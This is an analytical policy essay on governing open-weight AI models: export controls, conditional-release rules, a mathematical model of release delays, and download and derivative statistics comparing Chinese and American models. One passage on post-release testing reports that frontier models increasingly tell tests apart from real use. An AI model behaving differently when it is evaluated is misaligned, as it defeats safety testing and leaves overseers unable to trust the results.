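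A law requiring approval before publication, as in the MONITOR Act, would let Washington block a release more directly than export control would, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

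After a model is released, the government can still control some of what people need to use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls still work if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, even if the data center is in another country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese lab to use a published frontier model for large-scale research, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from running a small model on a few machines.

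### What closed developers say and what they sell

On July 22, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later the joint statement in favor of open weights appeared, with OpenAI among its signatories. These positions conflict less than they seem to. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which the company had not described in detail. The spokesperson said China's progress showed that the government needed to evaluate new models quickly and get the most powerful tools to cyber defenders, and was not an argument against openness.

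The joint statement is also compatible with keeping frontier models closed. It recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialized models for everything else. OpenAI can agree with that while publishing gpt-oss and selling its best models as a service. Google can too, since it sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma.

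Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He wants the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He writes that whether open weights add to the risk "should emerge from testing", and he mentions research that might make them safer. He says the tests would need to be global, with China taking part. None of the three companies argues here that the strongest models must stay closed whatever the tests show, though all three keep their own strongest models closed.

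Axios notes that closed developers stand to gain if the government scrutinizes open models more closely. Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but expects restrictions to favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

The policies differ in how much they serve safety and how much they serve Anthropic's sales. Banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would greatly help Anthropic's sales but do very little for safety, since criminals would ignore the ban. Amodei says as much and opposes it, which is some evidence that he is not simply defending his market. Action against distillation would protect both national security and Anthropic's revenue. Mandatory testing could also favor closed developers, even with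 an exemption for weaker models. If testers assume that users will strip out the safeguards, an open model will be less likely to pass than an equally capable closed one. That would be fair if the assumption is right, but it would still help Anthropic's business.

The irreversibility argument doesn't depend on trusting the companies. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, make the same case about copies and stripped safeguards, though they still value open models and want shared standards for deciding when a release is safe. Even the July signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The dispute is over how dangerous the models are and who should decide, and a company's interests are a good reason to be cautious about its views on those questions.

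Independent researchers also point to drawbacks that closed developers have little reason to emphasize. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed developers give special access to researchers who study cyberdefense, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. If the strongest models stay closed, fewer outsiders can check whether they are as safe as their makers say.

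### Selling access instead of weights

The main objection to keeping the strongest models closed is that a lead in closed models brings little influence if the rest of the world builds on someone else's. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the June shutdown that depending on American AI is a risk. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

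Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to Washington. A large model can't be trained overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and the sales pitch. But the pitch shows what the sellers thought customers feared. Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised its customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

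Defenders of the frontier-first position can reply that closed models can also reach foreign customers, as a service. BIS has long held that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server has not received an export, as long as the customer can't download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer gets a stronger model than any available for download, and the developer can still monitor use, repair the model and refuse service. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves want American models to stay "open to the world" and object to cutting off access. A developer could address much of that objection without publishing any weights.

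The November chip rule even favors this kind of export. It adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can get advanced chips to run an open model itself.

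Foreign customers fear the same control that makes a closed model attractive to Washington. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled American technology. If it became law, the government would have firmer authority for another shutdown, and foreign customers would have more reason to prepare for one. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off. Such limits would make American services easier to trust, but each would give up some of the control that justified keeping the models closed.

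A hospital that can't send its records abroad and a drone that has to work offline need models that run locally, whatever Washington promises. Under the frontier-first position, open models that trail the frontier can serve these users. Closed models have a better chance of winning customers who could use either kind. If progress is slow, many of these customers will probably accept a slightly weaker open model in exchange for independence. If progress is fast, the hosted model may be so much better that they accept the risk of losing access to it.

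## The case for conditional release

Under conditional release, a developer publishes a model's weights if the model meets a set condition, and otherwise keeps them on its own servers. Some people on opposite sides of the argument already accept parts of this compromise. Nathan Lambert wants America to lead in open models but prefers that the very best ones stay closed for several months. Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, calls open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

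How well this works depends on the condition. There are four main kinds, and they can give opposite answers about the same model.

### Four conditions

The simplest condition is a fixed delay behind the frontier, where a lab may publish a model once closed models of the same strength have been on sale for a set time, such as six months. Nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous, and users know roughly when to expect the next release. During the wait, selected defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws. But the delay alone doesn't make a model harmless. Labs may also use models internally for months before selling them, so the published model can trail the real frontier by more than the set delay. *Position* (2025) proposes a variant in which any lab that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" of it, trained with the same data and objectives.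 Outsiders could study the analog and apply what they learned to the safety of the large model.

Under an absolute limit, evaluators test how much a model can help with specified dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer keeps the weights closed if the result is too high. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version. It is a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full because the risk stays acceptable even after someone fine-tunes it maliciously. A yellow model gets a staged release or goes only to approved users. The developer suspends the release of a red model.

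Tse and colleagues want lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can refuse requests and close accounts. They also describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners to test, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

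A relative limit compares the model with what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi or Qwen, keeping an American model closed protects hardly anyone. The Biden administration used similar reasoning when its export rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

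A relative limit has to specify how much added danger it allows, because a new model is rarely exactly as dangerous as an old one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss and concluded that publishing it could add new capabilities for biological misuse. OpenAI published the model anyway. It may have been right that the added danger was tolerable, but it decided how much to tolerate when it already wanted to publish.

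The fourth design, a legal safe harbor, protects developers from a particular law if they meet conditions such as a delay, a test or a comparison with existing models. A safe harbor is an incentive, so a developer that doesn't want the protection can ignore the conditions.

### Who tests, and what happens when a rival publishes first

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system that mostly follows the absolute-limit design. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The paper points to the "safety case" used by Britain's AI Security Institute, a set of precise claims about a system's safety with evidence and arguments for them. For the most sensitive threats, the institutes could work with security agencies and use classified data.

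Most models would stay fully open under this system. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it under strict conditions, much as they now get medical data from UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox without downloading the weights. If none of these arrangements made a model safe enough, the developer would not release it at all.

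Özcan and colleagues recognize that a rival can undermine conditional release. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights closed. DeepSeek's updated R1, with open weights and few restrictions, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. Still, one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. Özcan and colleagues hope that safety institutes in different countries will agree on common standards, but they give no rule for a developer whose rival ignores those standards.

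The leading AI labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes granting this safe harbor if the labs publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version passes an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are now voluntary one-offs, so startups can't plan around them. Regular releases would also let cloud companies compete to host American models, which would push prices toward the cost of computing.

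The proposal's summary doesn't specify who would evaluate the models or how long the delay would last. If a model failed its evaluation, its weights would be held back, but Congress would still have to decide whether the lab kept its antitrust protection. A lab that kept the protection and didn't want to publish would have little reason to fix the problem, but if failing meant losing the protection, the evaluators would come under pressure to pass the model. The summary also has no special rule for when a rival publishes first, so an American model might remain closed after an equally dangerous Chinese one had become public.

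The bargain also depends on how much the labs need the protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". If labs can already discuss safety lawfully, they have little reason to release weights in exchange for permission. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, think the problem is real and that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. But if Congress grants that protection unconditionally, it can no longer offer it in return for open weights.

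Under Hedlin's plan, the government would pay for American open models only if they meet its standards. Agencies buying customized or self-hosted models would prefer secure American open ones to closed ones. Hedlin also wants closed labs to consider selling American open developers the right to distill their best models, which could help those developers improve more cheaply than by training on their own.

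Under this plan the government decides what counts as safe, but a developer whose model fails the test loses only the payment and could still publish the model. Because the money is for *frontier* open models, the plan would encourage developers to build the models that most need strict testing. Hedlin treats a rival's release as a reason for America to go ahead, since staying out would leave the world with Chinese models that may be more dangerous. That is a good argument for building a safer alternative, but it doesn't settle what to do with an American model that fails the safety criteria.

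### One model under four rules

Suppose an American company finishes a model called Cedar, which matches the best closed model of eight months ago in general ability. Cedar refuses to help with cyberattacks, but when testers fine-tune it as a criminal might, it breaks into practice networks well enough to exceed the limit for cyberattack ability. The best open model, from a Chinese lab, falls just below that limit. Two months later, another Chinese lab publishes a model as good at cyberattacks as Cedar.

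| Condition | When the company finishes Cedar | After the second Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay behind the frontier | Publish | Cedar is already public |
| Absolute limit on cyberattack ability | Keep closed, perhaps with access for vetted users | Keep closed |
| No more dangerous than the best open model | Keep closed | Publish |
| Safe harbor with independent tests | Cedar fails, so the company need not publish, though it may | Depends on whether the evaluators compare Cedar with the Chinese model |

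Suppose instead that Cedar matches the best closed model of last month but is poor at everything on the list of dangers. The company could publish it at once under the absolute limit, but would have to wait another five months under the fixed delay. A delay alone can therefore allow the release of a dangerous model and hold back a harmless one. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the tests being right.

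The harder choice is between the absolute and relative limits once the second Chinese model is out. If Cedar then stayed closed, America would lose users, and the restriction would do little to stop attackers, who could download the equivalent Chinese model. The relative limit is more sensible in this case.

Applied repeatedly, though, the relative limit has a serious flaw, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer may exceed the best open model by 5%, the permitted level of danger doubles in about 14 releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such increases can add up to a large risk even if each one looks acceptable. Adding an absolute ceiling to the relative limit would stop this increase among developers who obey it. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker measure, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has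 changed what the threshold should be.

### How much protection a delay buys

The value of any of these limits depends on whom it delays. A foreign intelligence agency that can't download a model may steal it, distill it or use a foreign equivalent. A volunteer who maintains widely used software has fewer options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows mathematically that keeping a model closed can therefore delay defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop.

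In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), and publication gives the group something new only in that case. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year the adversaries would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders 50%. Publication at that point would be more likely to help defenders than sophisticated adversaries. But it would also help opportunistic attackers, most of whom have almost no other way to get the capability, so it could still do more harm than good.

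Commey also considers a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model some time before the public does. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

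Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2. With Commey's rate for adversaries, a six-month window succeeds 52% of the time and a one-year window 64%. An unlimited window succeeds only 68% of the time, because adversaries keep finding other routes. On these assumptions, the second six months add far less than the first, which favors a fairly short delay. If defenders were slower, they would need a longer window and would still succeed less often.

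The rates are assumptions, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and don't predict outcomes. Commey varied 13 inputs, including the rates, and found that immediate release, a defender-first window and continued control could each come out best. How often each did so depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model can't establish which policy Washington should choose, but it shows what a reviewer should measure before deciding, especially how soon each group would get a substitute and how fast defenders can act.

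### Limits that come too late, or from only one country

Özcan and colleagues worry that society may discover it has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have misused a published model. Experts can also disagree about how close that threshold is. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological risk, one from the National Academies of Sciences and one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI could not yet automate the creation of a biological weapon. The National Academies focused on specialized design tools and mentioned general-purpose models only as a possible future concern, while RAND warned that those models were quickly approaching expert level. Evaluators who relied on RAND would probably set a much stricter limit today than those who relied on the National Academies.

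Supporters of conditional release can answer this by setting the limit well below the point of danger. Tse and colleagues use "yellow lines" as early warnings for this purpose. Some harmless models would stay closed longer than necessary, but that mistake is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous model.

Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, fears that limits on open models will be too strict. In July he expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He also predicted that officials would raise the limit more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed labs lobby more effectively. The White House instead exempted open models from its voluntary review in August. Lambert's worry still applies to any future limit, because a threshold that was sensible when set could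 soon keep ordinary models closed.

Lambert's stronger objection is that one country's limit does little if others publish. Criminals can download a foreign model even if American companies are barred from releasing one like it, so he thinks only a global agreement could cap open models, and he considers that a long way off. Amodei of Anthropic likewise thinks safety tests would have to be global. A national limit can still delay public access to a capability, but only until a foreign lab publishes it, which is another reason to combine a limit with a rule for what happens when a rival goes first.

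### Abilities that appear after release

Ordinary tests show only what a model does as shipped, and a skilled attacker may be able to get more from it. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to attack the weights before release by fine-tuning them on harmful material, editing them and merging them with other models. The evaluators would then compare the altered model with tools people can already get. This testing is expensive. It also requires full access to the weights, so a law would have to protect them from theft during testing.

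Even a thorough test covers only the techniques its designers know about. The published weights stay the same, but people keep finding better ways to fine-tune them and connecting them to better software tools, so a model that passes in January could become dangerous in June. Tse and colleagues also note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. And according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody yet knows how effective safeguards for open models will be, or how much risk those models will add compared with closed ones.

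The best argument for requiring both a test and a delay is that customers and attackers will reveal abilities that the evaluators missed. If the developer sells access to the model for some months before publishing its weights, it can still withdraw the model when those abilities appear. The delay can't reveal everything, since customers of a closed service usually have less freedom to alter a model than people who can download it.

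### Users lost during the wait

A delay also gives users time to choose another model. Hedlin cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If Chinese open models trail by about as much in general ability, an American model published after a twelve-month delay would arrive five to eight months behind them. The American model would arrive first only if its delay were shorter than the Chinese lag. But its release would then give everyone, including rivals, a stronger model than they could download before. A relative limit has the same problem if it covers general ability.

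Supporters of conditional release can reply that a model doesn't need to be the strongest to win users. The Manhattan Institute expects a dependable schedule and competition among hosts to attract developers. It also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their guardrails, than American ones. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers can promote openness by helping people adopt existing models, without publishing ever more powerful ones.

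A limit can also apply only to dangerous abilities. An American model could then surpass every Chinese one at translating Malay or summarizing medical records without giving attackers anything new. This is much harder in programming, because a model that is very good at finding and fixing flaws in code will usually be good at finding flaws to exploit. With a strict limit, America would therefore probably lose more users among software developers than among hospitals and government offices.

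## Whether adoption lasts and brings influence

Losing software developers to a Chinese model during a delay matters to America only if they would otherwise have stayed with an American one, and if their staying would have benefited the country. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only in late July 2025.

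Lambert campaigns for American open models, so an alarming count helps his cause. Other counts also put China ahead, though by very different margins.

### What a download counts

Hugging Face records a download whenever someone's software requests a model's files. A hospital that saves a model to its own server and runs it for three years may add one download, while a programmer whose automated tests fetch a small model fifty times a day adds fifty a day. This favors small models, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. The count excludes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

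Derivatives are a better sign of commitment, because somebody has done further work on the base model. Lambert and Brand count a derivative if its maker named a tracked model as its base and it has more than five downloads. They leave out copies that only convert a model to run on personal computers. By this measure, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and nearly all of that was Qwen. Many derivatives probably have few users, though. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of the models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

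Other studies of downloads cover different models and periods. Hugging Face (2026) counted every kind of AI model on its site over one year and put China's share of downloads at 41%. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* cites the same report as putting America's share at 36.5%. The Decoder published a ranking for 2025 that includes only downloads in a model's first year. The shares for language models below are calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals.

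| What the count covers | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Prominent language models | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% |
| All AI models on Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| All AI models, in their first year only | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |

A cumulative count understates China's current lead because it includes the months when Mistral, a French company, and then Llama were ahead. America does better in Hugging Face's count, probably because that count includes older American models for processing text and images that many programs still download. America's share is lower in the first-year ranking, which leaves those models out. The one-year figure of 62% is the most relevant to a policy about language models.

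Figures from the second half of 2026 show no American recovery. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba's monthly rate is over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February, so the figure may cover more models or websites than theirs. Alibaba also claimed over 300,000 Qwen derivatives. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's summer report counted about half as many, 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, but this was still 4.7 times the number for Llama. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) put the count above 170,000 by the end of November, roughly in line with that daily rate.

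South Korean developers' preferred base models changed from American to Chinese within three years. Accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, of which 49.3% were built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. In 2023, 1.2% were built on Chinese models and 79.5% on American ones. Ma (2026) reported these figures in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting them, but they come from a South Korean think tank.

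### What Llama's fall says about switching

OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. In January 2025, Llama handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic on it, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. By August, no version of Llama was among the ten most-used open models, so its share was zero in the data OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand, which cover only each month's top ten. Some people may still have been using it. Over 14 months, Chinese models' share of this traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7%.

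Leading Chinese developers can lose users just as fast. DeepSeek had 75.6% of the traffic in June 2025 and 31.1% the following January. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, released a model called MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% a month later. A programmer can change models on OpenRouter by editing a name in the code and perhaps rewriting some instructions. When switching is this easy, users choose models on quality and price, and a model's past popularity does little to keep them.

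OpenRouter exaggerates how readily users in general switch models. According to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), it handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens and leans toward open models by design. It also attracts people who want to try different models. The 72.7% figure leaves out closed models such as Claude. But even with closed models included, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, with Claude Opus 4.7 seventh, as 龙 reported in July in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. On Vercel, a platform for web developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June.

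Llama did much better among people who fine-tune models. Its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% in February 2026, although Meta had released few models in the meantime. A team that has fine-tuned Llama already has working code, suitable hardware and test results to compare with, and would have to redo some of that work to switch to Qwen.

That obstacle to switching was too small to save Llama's lead, since Llama lost three quarters of its peak share in 18 months. Some of the remaining 11% may come from users who chose Llama on its merits. In May 2026 the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded model of its size, and that size suits common hardware. So 11% probably overstates how much use a former leader keeps through habit alone.

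Neither figure covers systems already in service. A company with a Llama model running inside its accounting software has to retest the whole product before replacing the model, and it may see no reason to do so while the old one works. It could keep using Llama for years without producing a new download or derivative. Switching costs are probably highest for systems like this, but public data barely covers them.

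The Chinese labs that had built their early models on Llama did not stay with it either. They were competing with it within about two years, so Meta's early lead gave it no lasting influence over them.

Qwen has lasted longer at the top. It has had at least 40% of new derivatives since May 2025. The tools that developers have built around it may be part of the reason, but Alibaba has also kept publishing good models in many sizes. Its latest, Qwen3.8-27B, gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any model before it. Users may be staying because each new Qwen is good, in which case they would leave when a better model came along. Llama is a better test of lock-in because Meta stopped keeping up.

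### Users who come back

If users leave easily, America can also win them back. Total downloads are a poor guide to this because they favor small and old models, so Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric (RAM) that compares models of similar size at the same age:

RAM = a model's downloads t days after release ÷ the tenth-highest download count in its size class t days after release

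OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model in the same size class scored about 7 at both points, and two prominent larger Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, never reached 1. So being American did not keep developers from using the OpenAI and Nvidia models.

The comparison makes the two models look somewhat stronger than they are, because few strong models compete in their class (100 to 250 billion parameters). In May 2026 GPT-OSS 120B led the class with 37.8 million downloads, followed by four Mistral models from 2024. The class is also a small part of the market. According to 华尔街见闻, models above 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads of models of known size. Chinese models can score equally well in other classes, as GLM-5 did when it reached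 20 after a month.

In early 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* judged that nobody could overtake Qwen in total adoption that year, but that America could well have the smartest open models again. Having the smartest models would not necessarily bring the most users, because a popular large model might win over companies that run demanding software while students and hobbyists who need small models stayed with Qwen. Newer American models such as Amazon's Ergo may do better, but one good release would not keep users for long.

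### Governments are slower to change

Governments building national language models choose a base model less often than programmers do. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyzes an index of such projects that its author helped compile for CNAS. As of January 2026, governments outside the United States and China were backing 50 language-model projects. Of these, 23 disclosed that they built at least partly on an existing open model. Some used several, so the index lists 36 choices of base. Llama accounts for 14, Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. American companies supplied nearly two thirds of those 36, while most new derivatives on Hugging Face at the time built on Qwen.

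Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile have projects based on Llama. Before 2025 only Singapore had one based on Qwen. During 2025 Qwen gained one project per quarter, two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. If this continues, Chinese models could supply about a quarter of new government projects by the end of 2027.

American models therefore keep an advantage among governments that they have lost among developers. But the index counts decisions from several years, and many of the Llama projects date from when Llama was the obvious choice. Mistral's record suggests that governments could stop starting new projects with American models. The index shows no new Mistral-based project in the rest of 2025 after Poland announced one built partly on Mistral that February. European governments increasingly trained models from scratch, as Switzerland did with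 Apertus and Spain with ALIA. An American open model would have to compete with these projects as well as with Qwen.

### What use brings to the supplier's country

CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) argues that open models are becoming critical to each country's soft power, its ability to influence others by attraction instead of pressure. It recommends more support for American open models to counter the influence China hopes to gain. Soft power is too broad to test as a whole, but some of its expected benefits can be tested separately.

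**Revenue.** Use of open models is growing fast. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customized models alone. The company said this business had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert warns that all measurements of open-model adoption are "incredibly imprecise". The money from these tokens also goes first to Fireworks.

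The developer gets a share of hosting companies' revenue only if its license or a private deal requires one. Qwen's and DeepSeek's permissive licenses don't require one. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Moonshot and Meta now require hosting companies to sign a separate agreement once revenue passes $20 million. Developers have also tried to make users display the model's name, but Lambert says these conditions "largely have never stuck", and courts have not tested many of the license terms.

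Low prices also limit what anyone can earn. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a combined benchmark, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. At those prices, an open model would need four times as much use to earn the same revenue, before the host took its share. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether Chinese companies can turn adoption into lasting business. America as a whole might still gain from open models because its cloud companies can host them, but those companies can host Chinese models too.

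**Chips and cloud computing.** The same problem weakens the case for chip demand, because American chip companies are already profiting from Chinese models. Chinese models lead in downloads, but daily.dev points out that Nvidia still dominates the hardware they run on. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models or model versions in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organization. Hugging Face thinks they do this largely to show off their chips. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters from those months were adapted from Chinese ones, some only to suit particular hardware.

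Making American models the default would therefore add few American chip sales today. It would mainly protect those sales in case Chinese developers design their models for Chinese chips, as Lambert expects them to do over time. That protection might be valuable, but the United Arab Emirates shows that a country can choose its models and its computing suppliers separately. In September 2025, a university there and the technology company G42 released K2-Think, which builds on Qwen 2.5. Months earlier, the country had announced Stargate UAE, a huge data-center project with American partners.

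**Technical standards.** Luong warns that America could lose the ability to set technical standards and norms if the world builds on Chinese models. The best evidence for this is that other developers have copied Chinese methods. DeepSeek's R1 popularized large open models with a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computing power by using only part of the model for each token. It also made step-by-step reasoning more popular. In March 2026, Luong described both as standard in leading models.

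DeepSeek gained prestige from this but little control, because it had not invented mixture of experts and anyone can use the design without its permission. A rule adopted by an international standards body would be more powerful, because companies might have to follow it to sell their products. Luong gives examples of popular methods, which do not show that downloads bring influence over such rules.

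Luong also describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which brings more adoption. The loop works when users publish their improvements or send data back. But the maker of an open model doesn't see what people do with their own copies, so it learns less from each user than a closed developer does. The industrial data that Luong worries about most comes from China's own factories, and American models abroad would do little to change that.

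**Political content.** A model's training shapes how it answers questions about history and politics, so its developer could influence users from the first day. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski applies this concern to both American and Chinese models. A government that uses an American model to judge its exposure to American sanctions gives up some of its independence, and so does a foreign company that uses a Chinese model to assess its supply-chain risks.

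Customization might weaken this influence or spread it further. Researchers in Montreal trained a version of Qwen, called AfriqueQwen, on 20 African languages. Any political slant in Qwen's answers that survived the training could now reach people whom Alibaba never tried to serve, though Alibaba's influence would shrink if the training changed that slant. Rohozinski doesn't report testing whether the slant survives customization, or whether a model's answers change anyone's opinions. The concern is plausible, but download counts don't measure political influence.

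**Security dependence.** The most direct form of influence is the power to cut off another country's access, and this is where open weights bring the least influence. Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on the subject in June 2026, days after Washington blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that people abroad worried less about the model's dangers than about America having a "kill switch". It predicts that countries will seek guaranteed access to foreign models while building alternatives at home, including modified foreign open models, in case that access fails.

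Countries would keep a downloaded model partly because it makes them harder to pressure, which also prevents its developer from threatening them. They still depend on the developer for new versions. If Meta and Alibaba publish fewer of their best models, many national projects will need a new base model, but they could turn to Gemma or Mistral, or train their own. A developer that withheld new models to pressure them would also lose adoption.

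Closed models create much stronger dependence than open ones, at least among countries that accept them. Stanford FSI suggests America could offer assured access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. It also says other countries often don't consider the United States a credible long-term partner. An open release could reduce that distrust, and goodwill may be the most realistic kind of influence to expect from one. But goodwill is hard to measure, and three of the four national projects of 2025 based on Qwen, a Chinese model, are in countries that remain key American partners.

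### How many years the benefits need

The speed of past changes roughly suggests how long an American model would have to stay in wide use to bring each benefit. The estimates for formal standards and public opinion are the least certain.

| Benefit | Years of wide use | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for hosting companies | Less than 1 | Xiaomi's model won over a quarter of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in about a month |
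| Revenue for the developer | 2 or more, if it comes | Chinese developers were still looking for reliable business models almost a year after R1 |
| Chip and cloud sales | Less than 1 | Each use needs computing at once, though it need not be American |
| Developers' loyalty to one country's chips | 3 to 5 | Models, software tools and data centers would all have to change |
| Popular technical methods | 1 to 2 | R1's main methods were standard 14 months after its release |
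| Formal technical standards | 5 to 10 | Companies and governments have to negotiate them, and the power America gained from open-source software took decades |
| Political content | None for the answers, perhaps 5 or more for public opinion | Users see the answers immediately, but opinions usually change slowly |
| Dependence of government services | 2 to 4 | Llama became the most common base for national projects within three years of its first release |

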